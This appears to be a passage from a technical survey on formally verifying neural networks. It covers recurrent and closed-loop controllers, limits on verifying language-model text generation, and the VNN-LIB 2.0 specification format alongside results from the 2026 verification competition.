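The answer to the first query is no, because m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the bound still holds at the next step. The answer to the second is also no, because 3t is at most 15. The queries would be just as small for 500 steps and a limit of 1,501. The unrolled query also needs an "or" over the steps at which the output might be too high. Here t is a variable, so one inequality is enough. This simple form works only if the condition is the same at every step.

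Software has to find the slope, which is 3 in this case. The first check fails if the slope is too small and the second fails if it is too large, so with one memory value the program can search by repeatedly halving the range of possible slopes. With several memory values that feed into each other, loosening the bound on one can invalidate the proof for another, so Jacoby and colleagues use an optimisation solver to choose all the slopes together.

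They tested this on networks that recognize speakers. Each network had about 220 neurons, but only one or two of its layers had memory, with two to eight units per layer. On an even smaller network, a query over 180 steps took 2.5 seconds, while Akintunde and colleagues' tool had not produced an answer after 24 hours. On the larger networks, the method proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%) over 2 to 20 steps, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the rest unresolved. Each query asked only whether the second most likely speaker could overtake the first, so a proof doesn't rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could.

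The method proved fewer queries over longer sequences because its bounds grow linearly with the number of steps, while the real values often level off. For example, if the network stored ReLU(½m + x) instead, m would never exceed 6. But m can be 3 at step 2, so the linear bound must rise by at least 3 per step, which makes it at least 57 at step 20. The constant invariant m ≤ 6 would work for any number of steps, since ½ · 6 + 3 = 6.

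### Recurrent networks in current tools

The verifier NNV has supported recurrent networks since 2023. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, it uses star sets to compute the set of possible hidden states at each step from the previous set and the current inputs, so it doesn't need to unroll the network. They cite speed-ups of 10 times over earlier methods for the exact version and 100 to 5,000 times for the approximate one.

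Bounds still loosen as sequences get longer. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, enlarged the permitted change to an input sequence until plain bound propagation failed, then tried to complete the proof by splitting a few neurons. They chose neurons with a large influence on the result and split the earliest first, because an error at an early step passes through all the later ones. In a network with 64 ReLU units, splitting completed the proof for 32 of 50 images read in 8 pieces, but for only 12 of 50 read in 32 pieces. For pen strokes with 45 steps, it completed 3 of 50 proofs. They also tested LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps, but only up to 32 units and seven steps.

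Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, handle recurrent controllers and formulas with nested temporal operators. Their method is fast partly because it carries the hidden state forward, so eight steps need only eight copies of the recurrent layer. Akintunde and colleagues rebuilt the controller's whole history at every step, which required 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies. Hosseini and colleagues also use bound propagation to determine the state of many ReLUs before the exact solver starts.

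Their main comparison used a simulated moon lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units. At five steps, the old encoding took over two hours and theirs took less than a minute. The old encoding exceeded the 10,000-second limit from six steps onward, while theirs took 7 to 9 minutes at ten steps. For a cart that balances a pole, they report finding invariants in 5 to 12 seconds. The invariants prove that a controller with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole up forever under a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion.

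They also checked two nested formulas, ◇[0,t] □[0,t] p and □[0,t] ◇[0,t] p, for t up to 9, where p means that an agent is at a landmark. Running time grew almost exponentially with t. They report that the first formula held and the second failed, but this is impossible for the formulas as printed. The first formula requires p to hold throughout some window that starts at or before step t and ends t steps after it starts. Any such window includes step t, so p holds at step t. The second formula requires p to hold at least once in every such window, so it must hold too. There must be an error in the results or in how the paper states them.

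### One turn of text generation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BEAVER* (2025) defines text generation as a loop. The model takes all the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and gives the longer text back to the model. The loop stops when the program picks a special end token.

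Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens by weighted averages whose weights depend on the text. The weights usually come from the softmax function, which, as Bollig defines it, turns scores x₁, …, xₙ into the values e^(xᵢ)/(e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)). A single evaluation therefore contains exponentials and products of input-dependent quantities, and a verifier needs relaxations for these operations as well.

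Picking a token adds a discontinuity. Suppose the model represents token A by the vector (1, 0) and token B by (0, 1), and the program picks the one with the higher score. If the verifier's bounds allow either token to have the higher score, the next evaluation has to cover both vectors. The smallest box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which represent neither token. Tighter bounds on the scores don't shrink this box unless they establish which score is higher. Otherwise, the verifier has to treat A and B as separate cases to exclude the extra points.

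With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible continuations of 100 tokens. If the prompt is fixed and the program always picks the most likely token, only one of them can occur, and running the model reveals it. Verification becomes difficult when the proof has to cover many prompts or random choices. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that a verifier that can only run the model, without using its internals, needs in the worst case a number of runs proportional to the number of possible inputs. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs that a program can describe without listing each one, such as all texts that match a pattern.

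Random choice also changes which statements can be true. In exact arithmetic, the softmax function gives every token a probability above 0. If the program picks tokens at random from the full vocabulary, every text has some chance of appearing, so "the model never writes this sentence" is always false. One can only prove that the probability is small, or change the program so that it excludes unlikely tokens.

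No known formula expresses a requirement such as "gives no dangerous instructions" in terms of token scores, or "the picture shows a stop sign" in terms of pixels. *BEAVER* acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A ban on a particular phrase is easy to write as a condition on successive tokens, but the model could give the same instructions in other words.

### What can be decided about models of text

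Alsmann and Lange (2025) study state space models, an alternative to transformers that updates a hidden state by a linear rule at each token. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, they prove that it is undecidable whether some input text makes a given model output 1 when the text can have any length. Bollig's notes cover the corresponding result for recurrent networks.

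The proof uses two-counter machines, as for closed loops, but here the input text lists the steps of a supposed run and the model only checks them. The hidden state tracks the counter values, and the model outputs 1 only if every step is valid and the run ends at the stop instruction. A text that passes this check exists exactly when the machine stops. The question remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

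Either of two practical limits makes the question decidable. If the text has at most n tokens, the problem is NP-complete, provided that n counts towards the size of the problem. If every number is stored in a fixed number of bits, a program can solve the problem in polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time. Alsmann and Lange show that this fixed-precision problem is as hard as any solvable in polynomial memory when the model's update rule depends on the current token. They prove this by translating LTL formulas over finite traces into such models.

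They add that Marco Sälzer and colleagues obtained similar results for transformer encoders, which read a whole text at once and don't generate any. For transformers in general, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites *Softmax transformers are Turing-complete* by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues. Turing-complete systems can compute everything a two-counter machine can, so it is undecidable in general whether they ever produce a given output. A deployed language model has a limited context and finite precision, which makes the question decidable in principle, but trying 10⁴⁷⁰ texts is impractical.

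### Guarantees for generated text

Most work on verifying transformers concerns a single evaluation. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) contrasts its own approach with existing algorithms that prove robustness. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies to transformers the general approach that Lin and Hong use for recurrent networks, which starts from loose bounds and refines them where necessary. If such a method proves that a small change to a sentence leaves its classification the same, we still don't know what a model would write after the sentence.

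*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents a method for certifying that tampering with the training data, within a given budget, could not have changed any of the first L tokens of an answer. Many models vote on each token, and the method computes how much tampering each vote can withstand. The lowest result applies to the whole passage, so if three tokens withstand 12, 9 and 15 changes, the passage withstands 9. The experiments use 500 groups of training data, and the hardware needed for that many makes real-time answers infeasible. Each certificate applies to only one prompt, and the protected answer may itself be harmful.

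*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is the text so far, and each possible next token leads to a new state. PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities, can express requirements such as "with probability at least 0.95, the text ends within 50 tokens".

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies the same logic to models that plan manufacturing steps, such as milling and drilling, and to models that write chemical formulas. For each input, it computes a certified interval for the probability that the output satisfies a rule, then summarizes the results over a population of inputs. Such an interval can arise when only some outputs have been explored. For example, if the first token is "yes" with probability 0.7 and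 "no" with probability 0.2, and every continuation of "yes" satisfies the rule while every continuation of "no" violates it, the rule holds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. Exploring the other tokens, which have a total probability of 0.1, narrows the interval. Long texts are difficult because an analysis that follows 99% of the probability at each step has followed only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 tokens.

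As of October 2026, none of these three approaches to generated text proves that a large language model meets a requirement throughout a long answer, whatever the prompt. Two weaker guarantees do not require analysing the network.

Statistical testing can bound how often a text generator violates a specification. If a program can check finished answers for violations and finds none across 3,000 independently drawn prompts, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation. The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so it does not protect against someone who searches for a prompt that causes a violation.

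Run-time monitoring checks a temporal rule while the model runs. Suppose an assistant must not send a payment before the user has confirmed it. A monitor only has to record whether a confirmation has arrived, and it blocks every payment until then. If the monitor correctly identifies payments and confirmations, the rule holds for runs of any length, whatever the network computes. Identifying them is easy if both are calls to other software but hard if they are sentences in a conversation. Blocking also can't enforce a liveness property such as "the assistant eventually answers the question".

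## What specification languages can express and what they lack

Each method in the earlier sections has its own way of writing a requirement, such as Python code or an STL formula. But different verifiers can only work on the same problem if it is written in a shared language, as it was for the thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition. Anything that language has no notation for must go into the network file or be left out.

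### One network, one input, one output

VNN-LIB 1.0, the format that the competition adopted in its second year, is a small part of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of general logic solvers. A specification is a list of assertions about the network's inputs, named X0, X1 and so on, and its outputs, named Y0, Y1 and so on. The network is in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. For the small network in the first section, five assertions are enough: X0 ≥ 1, X0 ≤ 3, X1 ≥ 0, X1 ≤ 2 and Y0 ≥ 3.2.

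There is no notation for a second network or a second evaluation of the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* describes how people worked around this by merging several networks into one file before verification. The verifier therefore checks a file that nobody deploys, and it can't reuse bounds between two copies of a network because the file doesn't identify them as copies.

Ladner and colleagues describe several such workarounds in the competition's benchmarks. One benchmark compares the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear function of its input, so its proposers added connections that carry the input through to the output. In another, networks predict how to run a power grid. The physical constraints contain sines and cosines, for which VNN-LIB had no notation, so the proposers built the constraint checks into the network. A third benchmark comes from a database system in which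 one network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers couldn't easily handle this switch, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the whole structure, and a proof about that network doesn't cover the original system.

VNN-LIB 1.0 is also long-winded. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness requirement for a network with 792 inputs that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The language had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in what they accepted. Sources also disagree about the arithmetic version 1.0 supported. Ladner and colleagues say it couldn't express linear arithmetic constraints, while *VNN-LIB 2.0* states that both versions have the same arithmetic operations.

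### What version 2.0 adds

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announced the new version and ready-made parsers that ran between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as those of some existing verifiers. A query now consists of a version number, a list of network declarations and a list of assertions. Each declaration names a network's inputs and outputs and gives the number type and shape of each. A network may have several inputs and several outputs. For example, it might take a picture and ten numbers of metadata, and return a box around an object and scores for 1,000 classes.

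A declaration can also name a hidden value, the output of an operation inside the network, so that assertions can constrain it. The stop-sign rule about "red" and "octagonal" would need such a declaration.

If two declarations refer to the same network file, the user marks one as equal to the other. If the networks have the same structure but different weights, for instance before and after retraining, the user marks them as isomorphic. Either label lets a verifier transfer bounds from one network to the other. *VNN-LIB 2.0* says this should make verification much more efficient but gives no measurements.

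Assertions are inequalities and equations between sums, differences and products, joined by "and" and "or" to any depth. The grammar has no "not", but formulas can be written without it, as they were for robustness values. Because of this nesting, the ten pentagonal landing zones fit into fifty inequalities, and any expansion into millions of clauses happens inside the verifier. The grammar is more permissive than the rules of the 2026 competition, which still describe specifications as an "or" of "and"s.

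The number types specify whether a query uses exact real numbers or floating-point arithmetic, which version 1.0 left open. A type such as float32 refers to the numbers the network uses when it runs. The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, and the user accepts that rounding may make the answer wrong.

The paper also defines exactly what a query means. A query is satisfiable if some choice of values for all declared inputs makes every assertion true. This definition depends on what an ONNX file computes, which has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX's documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. *VNN-LIB 2.0* therefore lists what any file format must supply, such as the values of each number type and the function that each model computes, and builds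 its own definitions on that list. The developers checked those definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs. A working group has been preparing a precise account of part of ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date.

### A loop with two steps

The new grammar is sufficient for a short closed loop. The following query is a construction from the published grammar, not an example from the paper. A controller turns a position x into a command u, and the plant moves to x′ = x + 0.1u. The vehicle starts between −1 and 1, and its position must not exceed 1.2 after one step or after two. Without the line for the version number, the query for a violation is:

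```
(declare-network step0
  (declare-input  x0 real [1])
  (declare-output u0 real [1]))

(declare-network step1
  (equal-to step0)
  (declare-input  x1 real [1])
  (declare-output u1 real [1]))

(assert (and (>= x0[0] -1.0) (<= x0[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== x1[0] (+ x0[0] (* 0.1 u0[0]))))
(assert (or (> x1[0] 1.2)
            (> (+ x1[0] (* 0.1 u1[0])) 1.2)))
```

The names step0 and step1 stand for two evaluations of the same controller. Only the assertion with the equation makes this a loop, because without it x1 would be a free input and the two evaluations would be unrelated. When Zhou and Tripakis tried to state such an equation in 2023, the verifiers they considered didn't accept it, but there is now a standard notation for it.

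Uncertainty in the plant fits too. If wind can shift the vehicle by up to 0.01, two inequalities that keep x1 within 0.01 of x0 + 0.1u0 replace the equation. Zhou and Tripakis's noisy maze multiplied each movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1, which one can write as

(x₁ − x₀ − 0.05u₀)(x₁ − x₀ − 0.1u₀) ≤ 0.

The product is negative or zero exactly when the movement x₁ − x₀ lies between 0.05u₀ and 0.1u₀.

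The query grows with the horizon. A loop with H steps and d state variables needs H declarations and (H − 1)d linking equations. At the size of the quadrotor benchmark, which has fifty steps and twelve state variables, that makes 50 declarations and 588 equations. The language has no loops, no variable for the step number and no temporal operators. A short program can write the file, but the verifier receives only the expanded text. The "equal-to" lines mark the controllers as identical, but nothing in the text marks the 49 groups of equations as describing the same plant. A tool would have to infer this before it could try induction.

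Some temporal formulas stay short because "and" and "or" can nest freely. For example, "until" with a window from 0 to 9 becomes ψ₀ ∨ (φ₀ ∧ (ψ₁ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ …))), which has 19 atoms. Written out directly, the formula ◇[0,9] □[0,4] p takes 50 atoms, only 14 of them distinct, because the language has no way to name a sub-formula and reuse it.

Assertions can only add, subtract and multiply. They cannot express the dynamics in Sasaki and colleagues' unicycle benchmark, where the position changes at the rate x₄ cos(x₃), because the grammar has no cosine. The user can put the plant's equations into a separate ONNX file, declare it as another network, and connect it to the controller with assertions. This leaves the controller's file unchanged. The competition's cersyve benchmark, on certificates for control systems, instead merges the controller, plant and certificate into one network.

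The two-step query may also cause trouble in practice because it gives no interval for x1, and many verifiers need one for every input. These verifiers have to compute an interval from the equation or substitute x0 + 0.1u0 for x1, which produces the unrolled graph of the earlier sections. Rounding is another problem. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample's inputs had to satisfy the specification exactly, while its outputs could be off by up to 0.0001. The linking equation contains both an input and an output, so a genuine counterexample may fail it if the verifier and the competition's reference software compute u0 with slightly different rounding. Allowing a small tolerance in the equation avoids this and keeps proofs valid, but then someone has to run the loop to confirm each counterexample.

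### "For every state there is a safe action"

The only quantifier in a query is "there is", which is enough to check a claim about every input because a counterexample is a single input. The claim "for every state in the region, there is a command that keeps the vehicle in the region" can't be checked with such a query, because its counterexample is a state in which every command fails, and the language has no notation for "every command".

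Declaring the command as another input tests whether every command keeps the state in the region, but the original claim is only that some command does. For example, in the loop x′ = x + 0.1u, where the region is −1 to 1 and u has the same range, the command u = 1 leads out of the region from x = 1. The query "is there a state and a command that lead out?" is therefore satisfiable. Yet the original claim is true, because u = −1 leads to 0.9.

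If there are only finitely many commands, the user can list them. With five possible advisories, a counterexample is a state in which all five fail, which can be written with an ordinary "and". If the commands form a continuous range, the user can test a few of them. Testing only u = −1 and u = 1 works for the region from −1 to 1, because from any state x in it, at least one of the next states, x − 0.1 and x + 0.1, is also inside. It fails for the region from −0.05 to 0.05, because both commands take the vehicle from x = 0 out of the region, while u = 0 keeps it in place. Li and colleagues use the rule that the best command lies at a corner for barrier functions, but that rule covers a single inequality that is linear in the command, and staying in an interval requires two.

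Another option is to supply the choice as a function of the state. "There is a safe command in every state" then becomes "the command that this controller chooses is safe in every state", which is an ordinary query about a network. If this controller fails, another might still succeed. Certificates work the same way, with a training program supplying the function V.

General logic solvers do accept mixed quantifiers, and for ReLU networks with linear plants the question remains decidable. CAISAR, a platform that passes specifications to many tools, can translate a network into a formula for such solvers. *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* reports testing this translation with the solver CVC5. The obstacle is size, since Z3 timed out on the larger maze controllers even without mixed quantifiers.

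### Comparing two runs

Some requirements compare what a network does on different inputs. Monotonicity is an example: if one input rises and the others stay the same, the output must not fall. Cordeiro and colleagues call requirements of this general kind hyper-properties and note that version 1.0 couldn't express them without special tooling. With two copies of a network f, a violation of monotonicity in x₁ is

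∃x, x′: x₁ ≤ x′₁ ∧ x₂ = x′₂ ∧ f(x) > f(x′).

The last inequality must be strict, because with "≥" two identical inputs would count as a violation. The parser in Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, didn't yet support strict inequalities.

The network from the first section, which computes the larger of x₁ and x₂, is monotone, and a proof of this shows why the label "equal" matters. Let z = x₁ − x₂ as before, and raise x₁ by d ≥ 0. The other two ReLUs depend only on x₂, so the output changes by ReLU(z + d) − ReLU(z). If a verifier bounds the two runs separately, it finds that the second output is at least 1 and the first at most 3.5, so the change is at least −2.5. Bounding both copies as one graph gives

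¾(z + d) − ¾(z + 1) = ¾d − ¾,

which is at least −0.75. No other slope for the lower line does better. But a verifier that knows that the two ReLUs are copies can compare them directly. The one in the second run receives a larger or equal input, and a ReLU never decreases, so the change is at least 0.

Global robustness requires that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other give outputs within δ of each other. The query again uses two copies of the network. For 28-by-28-pixel images, stating that the inputs are close takes 1,568 inequalities, two per pixel, because version 2.0 still has no notation for "every pixel".

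This requirement is too strict for class labels, because any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and almost identical inputs on either side get different labels. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a confidence-based version that allows such changes only near the boundary. The query then includes the condition that the network is confident about one of the two inputs. If confidence means a softmax probability, it contains exponentials and must be computed in a network file. A margin between the two highest scores would fit directly into an assertion.

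Comparing two runs of a closed loop works in the same way and needs 2H copies for H steps.

### Languages that produce queries

Vehicle, the language whose compiler Daggitt and colleagues presented in 2022, spares users from writing thousands of inequalities by hand. A user defines "valid image", "within ε" and "the network advises this label" once each. Robustness is then a short statement beginning "for all perturbations", and another definition applies it to every image in a data set. Vehicle has functions that process whole arrays step by step, so a user could in principle describe fifty steps of a loop in a few lines and let the compiler write out each step. Its types include array sizes, so the compiler can reject an image of the wrong size before verification starts. Vehicle can also pass a proved property to Agda for use in a proof about a larger program.

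CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for proving programs correct. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it also handles data sets and specifications with several networks. It connects to far more verifiers than Vehicle and can combine several of them. Its changelog, in *package caisar*, lists VNN-LIB output for nnenum and α,β-CROWN from June 2023. But its types don't include array sizes, so some mistakes appear only when the program runs.

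DNNV reduces properties to robustness queries. Cordeiro and colleagues criticize its language, DNNP, for lacking strong typing. DNNV also turns each case of a violation into a list of linear inequalities, so it cannot express the product of speed and acceleration in Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control query.

A compiler can't produce a query for something the verifier's input language excludes. Vehicle's syntax includes both "for all" and "there is", so a user can write "for every state there is a safe command". Both this statement and its negation mix the two quantifiers, so the compiler has to reject it unless it can eliminate one of them, for example by listing the commands if there are finitely many.

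Cordeiro and colleagues argue that neural-network verification is a programming-language problem, and that the field has neglected this side of it in favour of faster algorithms. They point out that developers often train a network for one version of robustness and verify another. Developers also verify the network with real numbers but deploy it with floating-point numbers, and the network is usually part of a larger program that has its own specification. Cordeiro and colleagues think many of these mismatches would disappear if compilers translated a single specification for the trainer, the verifier and the prover of the larger program.

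They call one of them the embedding gap. People state requirements in terms of the problem, while the verifier works only with the numbers that enter and leave the network. For example, for the cart with the rotating weight in the closed-loop competition, one controller's command is the network's output minus 10, while for two others it is the output times 11. If someone forgets the conversion, the verifier may produce a correct proof about a different controller from the real one. A compiler given the conversion could insert it each time.

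The two-step query supports part of the argument. A better language removed one obstacle from 2023, the missing notation for x′ = x + 0.1u, but it does not stop bounds from widening from step to step.

### VNN-LIB 2.0 in the 2026 competition

A verifier doesn't have to support the whole language. The standard defines fragments, for example by the kind of arithmetic allowed, and a "supports" command that reports what a verifier accepts. A tool that handles only one network at a time can reject the two-step query with a clear message. *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered verifier once, runs this command and stores the answer, so users can search for verifiers that accept, for example, polynomial arithmetic and convolutions.

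All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions of VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained something unknown to them. The main track's results are therefore weak evidence of how well the tools support the new features. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, required version 2.0. Each had 50 instances, for a total of 200 of the competition's 3,618.

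The organisers had not yet received descriptions of these four benchmarks when they wrote the report. The benchmarks' names suggest isomorphic and monotonic ACAS Xu networks, a network with several kinds of input, and cruise control with nonlinear arithmetic. None of the names suggests a loop of several steps.

Some tools scored points on the benchmarks that required version 2.0. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track required it, and each benchmark was worth at most 100 points, so any tool with more than 200 points must have scored on at least one of those four. α,β-CROWN had the maximum of 600 points. Vibecheck, which its team developed with an AI coding assistant, had 574 and must have scored on all four. PyRAT had 478 and must have scored on at least three. But points are relative to the best tool, so we can't tell even from a score of 100 how many of the 50 instances a tool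 solved.

PyRAT's team attributes its support for the new queries to its set representation, which tracks relations between several inputs and networks. Agate writes the specification into the network by converting the networks and the query into a single model that expresses whether the query is satisfied. DNNV does much the same, but it creates one network per case, whereas Agate handles all cases together. A late bug in Agate produced invalid counterexamples, so the idea didn't get a fair test. Agate had 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and it finished with no points.

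The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

### What a closed-loop format would need

The closed-loop competition still distributes its specifications as plain text. For cruise control, Sasaki and colleagues give the differential equations for both cars, the ranges of their initial positions and speeds, and a sentence saying that the car in front brakes suddenly and the cars must not collide in the next five seconds. Every team has to translate this into its own tool's input.

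Several parts of these descriptions have no counterpart in VNN-LIB 2.0. The plants follow differential equations, and the language has no notation for rates of change. The organisers also define discrete-time versions, in which the next state is the current state plus the rate of change times the step length. These are approximations, so a proof about one doesn't automatically cover the original plant. The controller acts at fixed intervals, between 0.1 and 1 second in the cruise-control, cart and unicycle benchmarks, and keeps its command constant in between. The tool immrax models only continuous feedback, and it could have reported that it doesn't support such a controller if this timing had been formally described.

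The aircraft collision benchmark has nine networks, and the advisory from the previous second determines which one runs next. VNN-LIB 2.0 could express this with a copy of all nine networks at each step and an "or" over the nine advisories. Ten steps would take as many as 90 declarations. A closed-loop format would need a direct notation for switching between networks.

*NN4SysBench*, a collection of networks used in computer systems, shows that demand for such specifications extends beyond vehicles. One of its networks controls how fast a computer sends data. The temporal specification for this network covers several steps, and the decision at each step affects the connection and therefore the network's next input. The version in the 2026 competition omits this application and covers three others.

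People have proposed or built parts of what is missing:

| Missing from VNN-LIB 2.0 | Existing proposals and tools |
|---|---|
| derivatives of a network, for conditions on continuous motion | the VNN-LIB developers have received proposals; α,β-CROWN can already bound gradients |
| sine, square root and similar functions in assertions | α,β-CROWN accepts them in its computation graph |
| temporal operators with a fixed horizon | Hashemi and colleagues translate STL into network layers; Hosseini and colleagues encode LTL formulas for recurrent controllers |
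| requirements for unlimited time | Teuber and colleagues derive queries from a proof about the plant; Giacobbe and colleagues combine automata with trained certificates |
| "for every … there is …" | Li and colleagues handle plants that are linear in the command; general logic solvers handle small networks |
| data sets and reusable definitions | Vehicle and CAISAR |
| a standard format for proofs | the VNN-LIB developers have received proposals; Marabou already produces proofs in its own format |
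| one format for plant, timing, controller and requirement | the closed-loop competition has none |

A compiler would be enough to support reusable definitions and temporal operators with a fixed horizon, because it can expand them into text that VNN-LIB 2.0 accepts. A requirement over unlimited time has no finite expansion, so the user or the tool also has to supply an invariant or another certificate.
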